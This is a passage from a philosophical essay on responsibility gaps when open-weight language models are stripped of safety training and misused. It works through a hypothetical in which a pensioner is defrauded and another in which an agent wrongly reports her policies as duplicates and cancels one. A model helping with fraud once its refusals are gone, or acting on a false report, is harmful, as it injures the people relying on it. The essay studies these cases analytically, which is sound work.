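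His comparison with Drupal is less convincing for stripped models. Drupal's security team fixes reported flaws and tells website owners to install the fixes, which honest owners want to do. A fraudster doesn't want his model repaired, and he runs it himself, so no product builder can restrict what it does. In the pensioner's case, only the modifier, the host and the developer could have hindered him, and the developer could do so mainly before it published the weights, so tracing who had control leads back to the release.

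### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Tracing is the philosophical idea that a person can be to blame for something they could not control at the time, because they freely made an earlier choice that led to it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended the idea in the 1990s. On their view, as Goetze (2022) summarises it in *Mind the Gap*, a person controls an act only if it comes from a mental process that is their own and responds to moral reasons. A driver may be too drunk to meet this condition when he hits a cyclist, but he is still to blame because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving home.

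Tracing responsibility back to the release answers the developer's plea that it had no control over the model at the time of the fraud, because it had full control when it published the weights. Tracing does not answer the separate plea that someone else committed the crime. The drunk driver's earlier choice led to his own bad driving, whereas the developer's choice led to a fraud by a stranger. The developer's share of the responsibility therefore depends on what it owes for enabling other people. If the release was justified, tracing the harm back to it gives no grounds for blaming the developer.

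The person must also have been able to foresee the results of the earlier choice. Suppose a driver takes a new hay fever tablet that carries no warning, falls asleep and hits a cyclist. Taking the tablet led to the accident, but she had no reason to think it was dangerous.

Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Goetze contrasts Michael Zimmerman, who thinks it is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong, with George Sher, who thinks it can be blameworthy if it comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make the person who they are. A developer's managers might be so eager to release a model before a competitor that they never wonder what a copy without its safety training could do. On Zimmerman's view, they are to blame only if one of them knowingly did wrong, for example by cancelling a test he knew was necessary, while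 on Sher's view they may be to blame because their ignorance came from their eagerness.

Sher's view is more plausible here, because otherwise the company that did the least to investigate its model would have the best excuse. But even on his view, tracing would not show that a developer was to blame for an ability that thorough tests had missed.

### Missing and unreachable culprits

When people say that nobody is responsible for a harm, they sometimes mean only that nobody can find the person who is. An investigator who knew about every download, message and motive could name that person. There is a culpability gap only if such an investigator would find nobody who deserves blame, even though it seems that somebody should. Five versions of the pensioner's case show the difference.

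Suppose the stranger who stripped the model uploaded it under his own name, and the fraudster has vanished. The fraudster is to blame for the fraud, and the modifier is to blame for giving criminals a model that would help them, unless he had a good reason to publish it and took care over who could get it. People are therefore responsible for the harm, but the pensioner may still get no money. A court might refuse to make the modifier pay for a purely financial loss, and he may have little to pay with. Finding him also doesn't relieve the developer of any responsibility it has, because, as Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility*, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among wrongdoers.

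Now suppose that the modifier used a throwaway account to stay anonymous. He did the same things for the same reasons, so he is just as much to blame, and the investigator could name him. The pensioner can't question or sue him, which is a serious loss to her, but it doesn't mean that nobody is to blame.

A host could make the people who alter models easier to find by checking uploaders' identities. Casper and colleagues list better ways of establishing where models come from among the field's unsolved technical problems. But matching a stripped copy to its original would identify the developer, which is already known, and not the person who altered it. Being the only party within reach is not a good enough reason to hold the developer responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat a warning by the philosopher John Danaher that people who can't find anyone to blame may look for a scapegoat.

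In this version, the fraudster uses the insurance company's model, whose refusals the company accidentally weakened when it fine-tuned the model to write clear letters. He is still to blame for the fraud. The company meant no harm, but it was careless if it didn't test the model's refusals before sharing it.

The developer's share of the blame depends on what it told the company. Sparrow thought that makers who disclose a machine's limits pass responsibility to anyone who uses it anyway, and Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without disclosing its dangers. If the developer knew that ordinary fine-tuning weakened its model's refusals and said nothing, it shares the blame. If it gave a clear warning, and the company ran sensible tests that missed the fraudster's way of asking, neither is to blame for the lost refusals. The company is the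 easiest party to make pay because it can be found and has assets. Making it pay is fair if it was careless, but harder to defend otherwise.

Suppose the original model refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help with fraud. Six people then adapt it one after another, for example to support a new language or run on a smaller computer, and each change reduces the number of refusals by 10. Each person compares the new version with the one before it and thinks the drop is tolerable. The sixth version refuses only 38 requests, although nobody set out to remove the model's safety training.

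In a similar case that Kiener discusses, an engineer's software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up the car, while the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because of both. Kiener argues that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the crash, even if neither was at fault. By the same reasoning, the pensioner could demand an explanation from all six modifiers if each drop helped the fraudster to get his letters. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility, and admits that nobody can realistically question everyone and that singling out one person would be arbitrary.

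A less arbitrary way to choose among people who publish models would be to require each of them to test the whole version they publish, not only the effect of their latest change. The sixth person would then have discovered that the model complied with 62 of the 100 requests. Without such a rule, the investigator would find six slightly careless people, perhaps in six countries, and no court could easily make any of them pay. Their combined fault may seem too small for the harm done to the pensioner. If each drop was too slight for any reasonable test to detect, nobody in the chain is to blame, although the fraudster still is.

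In the last version of the case, there is no fraudster and nobody asks for the harm. The pensioner's grandson uses a model stripped of its safety training as an agent to manage her household bills. He chose it because the original model refused to discuss the scam emails she receives. The model wrongly reports that two of her insurance policies are duplicates, and cancels one. A month later, a flood that the cancelled policy would have covered costs her all her savings.

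Removing the refusals may have contributed to the mistake. Aleksander Fafuła found that the models he tested with refusals removed used fewer words that express uncertainty, so the original model might have advised the grandson to check. But the modifier was only trying to stop the model from refusing.

Under Buytaert's principle, the investigator would look first at the grandson, who controlled what the agent could do. If he let it cancel policies without asking him, he was careless. But suppose he had to approve every cancellation, and he compared the two policies and reasonably mistook them for duplicates, the modifier had tested for side effects, and the developer had good grounds for releasing the model. The investigator would then find nobody to blame. She could not blame the model either, and deleting the grandson's copy would not punish anything. Unless an insurer or a public fund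 covers the loss, the pensioner has to bear it.

This is the only one of the five versions in which there may be nobody to blame, and that may not last long. The first accident of this kind might surprise everyone, but after fifty reports, anyone who publishes a similar model can foresee the next one. Open weights make it harder to act on those reports because the developer can't correct copies already in use. But it can still publish a warning, and if it knew about the fault and didn't warn people, it would be to blame for the accidents a warning could have prevented.

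### Whether such gaps exist, and whether they matter

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept them but are not worried. Daniel Tigard is in the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues against both pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because he thinks technology has not created one.

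The four versions with a fraudster support Tigard's view, since the fraudster is to blame in all of them and the technology mainly makes people harder to find. The cancelled policy is harder for Tigard to explain. He could say that it was an ordinary accident, like many that happened before AI, and that the grandson can still explain and apologise. This reply seems right as long as such accidents stay rare.

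Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a related position held by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone involved took reasonable care, and people accept this. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless failures of AI too, provided that the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. Their reply is especially strong for open weights, because even careful developers could disagree about which models are safe enough to publish.

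Kiener cites Peter Königs among those who argue that responsibility gaps are not a problem. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should sometimes welcome them. Blaming someone who did nothing wrong is worse than blaming nobody. But the pensioner may want things besides blame. She needs money, and she may want to know why a company gave strangers a model that could be used against her.

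### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener and Goetze think someone can owe a victim something without being at fault. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but people would be appalled if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him.

Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything the duty required. He calls this strict moral answerability. He supports it with John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains when a person fails to do it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The lorry driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing is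 to explain himself to the parents and acknowledge his part. He can still escape blame by showing that he took care.

Goetze compares software developers with parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents apologise and help to clean up, although they did not pour it. He thinks they owe this because nobody can say exactly where their influence on the child ends. Developers choose a system's training data and decide when its training is complete, so their choices are similarly mixed up with what it later does. He calls this relationship moral entanglement. Strong entanglement creates duties to apologise, explain what happened and help the victim, while weak entanglement gives only a reason to do these things.

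Goetze doesn't think strict liability can serve the same purpose. It can determine who must pay but not how to judge them morally, and it has no equivalent of praise for developers whose systems do good.

On Kiener's account, the developer in the pensioner's case has to answer to her even if releasing the model was justified, because it contributed to her loss and had a duty to guard against misuse. Goetze's account gives a less definite result, because the model's ability to write a convincing letter comes from the developer's work, but a stranger deliberately removed the safety training that was meant to protect her. The developer seems entangled enough to owe her an explanation, but it is less clear that a developer without fault owes her money.

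One objection is that the lorry driver hit the child himself, while two other people's choices separate the developer from the pensioner. If every distant contributor has to answer, the demand may become meaningless. Kiener's second condition limits the number, since a company that only supplied the developer's electricity has no particular duty to guard against fraud. That still leaves the developer, the host and possibly several modifiers. Kiener suggests one of them could volunteer to answer, which would avoid the unfairness of picking somebody. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable and is only giving others permission to ask.

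A more practical objection is that a company could publish a sympathetic apology after every fraud, pay nothing and release its next model in the same way. Kiener even suggests that if people established a fair practice of answering for harm, they might no longer need blame. That is too optimistic about companies, which may care more about losing money or their reputation than about having to explain themselves. Goetze would have developers go beyond apologizing and, depending on the case, compensate victims, correct the system, review how they build such systems or stop supplying a dangerous use. A developer can't correct a copy that has been stripped of its safety training, so changing how it releases its next model matters more.

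Kiener allows for blame if someone's answers reveal a fault. To answer the pensioner properly, the developer would have to tell her what its model could do with the refusals removed, why it published the weights anyway, and what it has changed since. If it never tested a copy with the refusals removed, it could not answer the first question, and she would have good reason to blame it.
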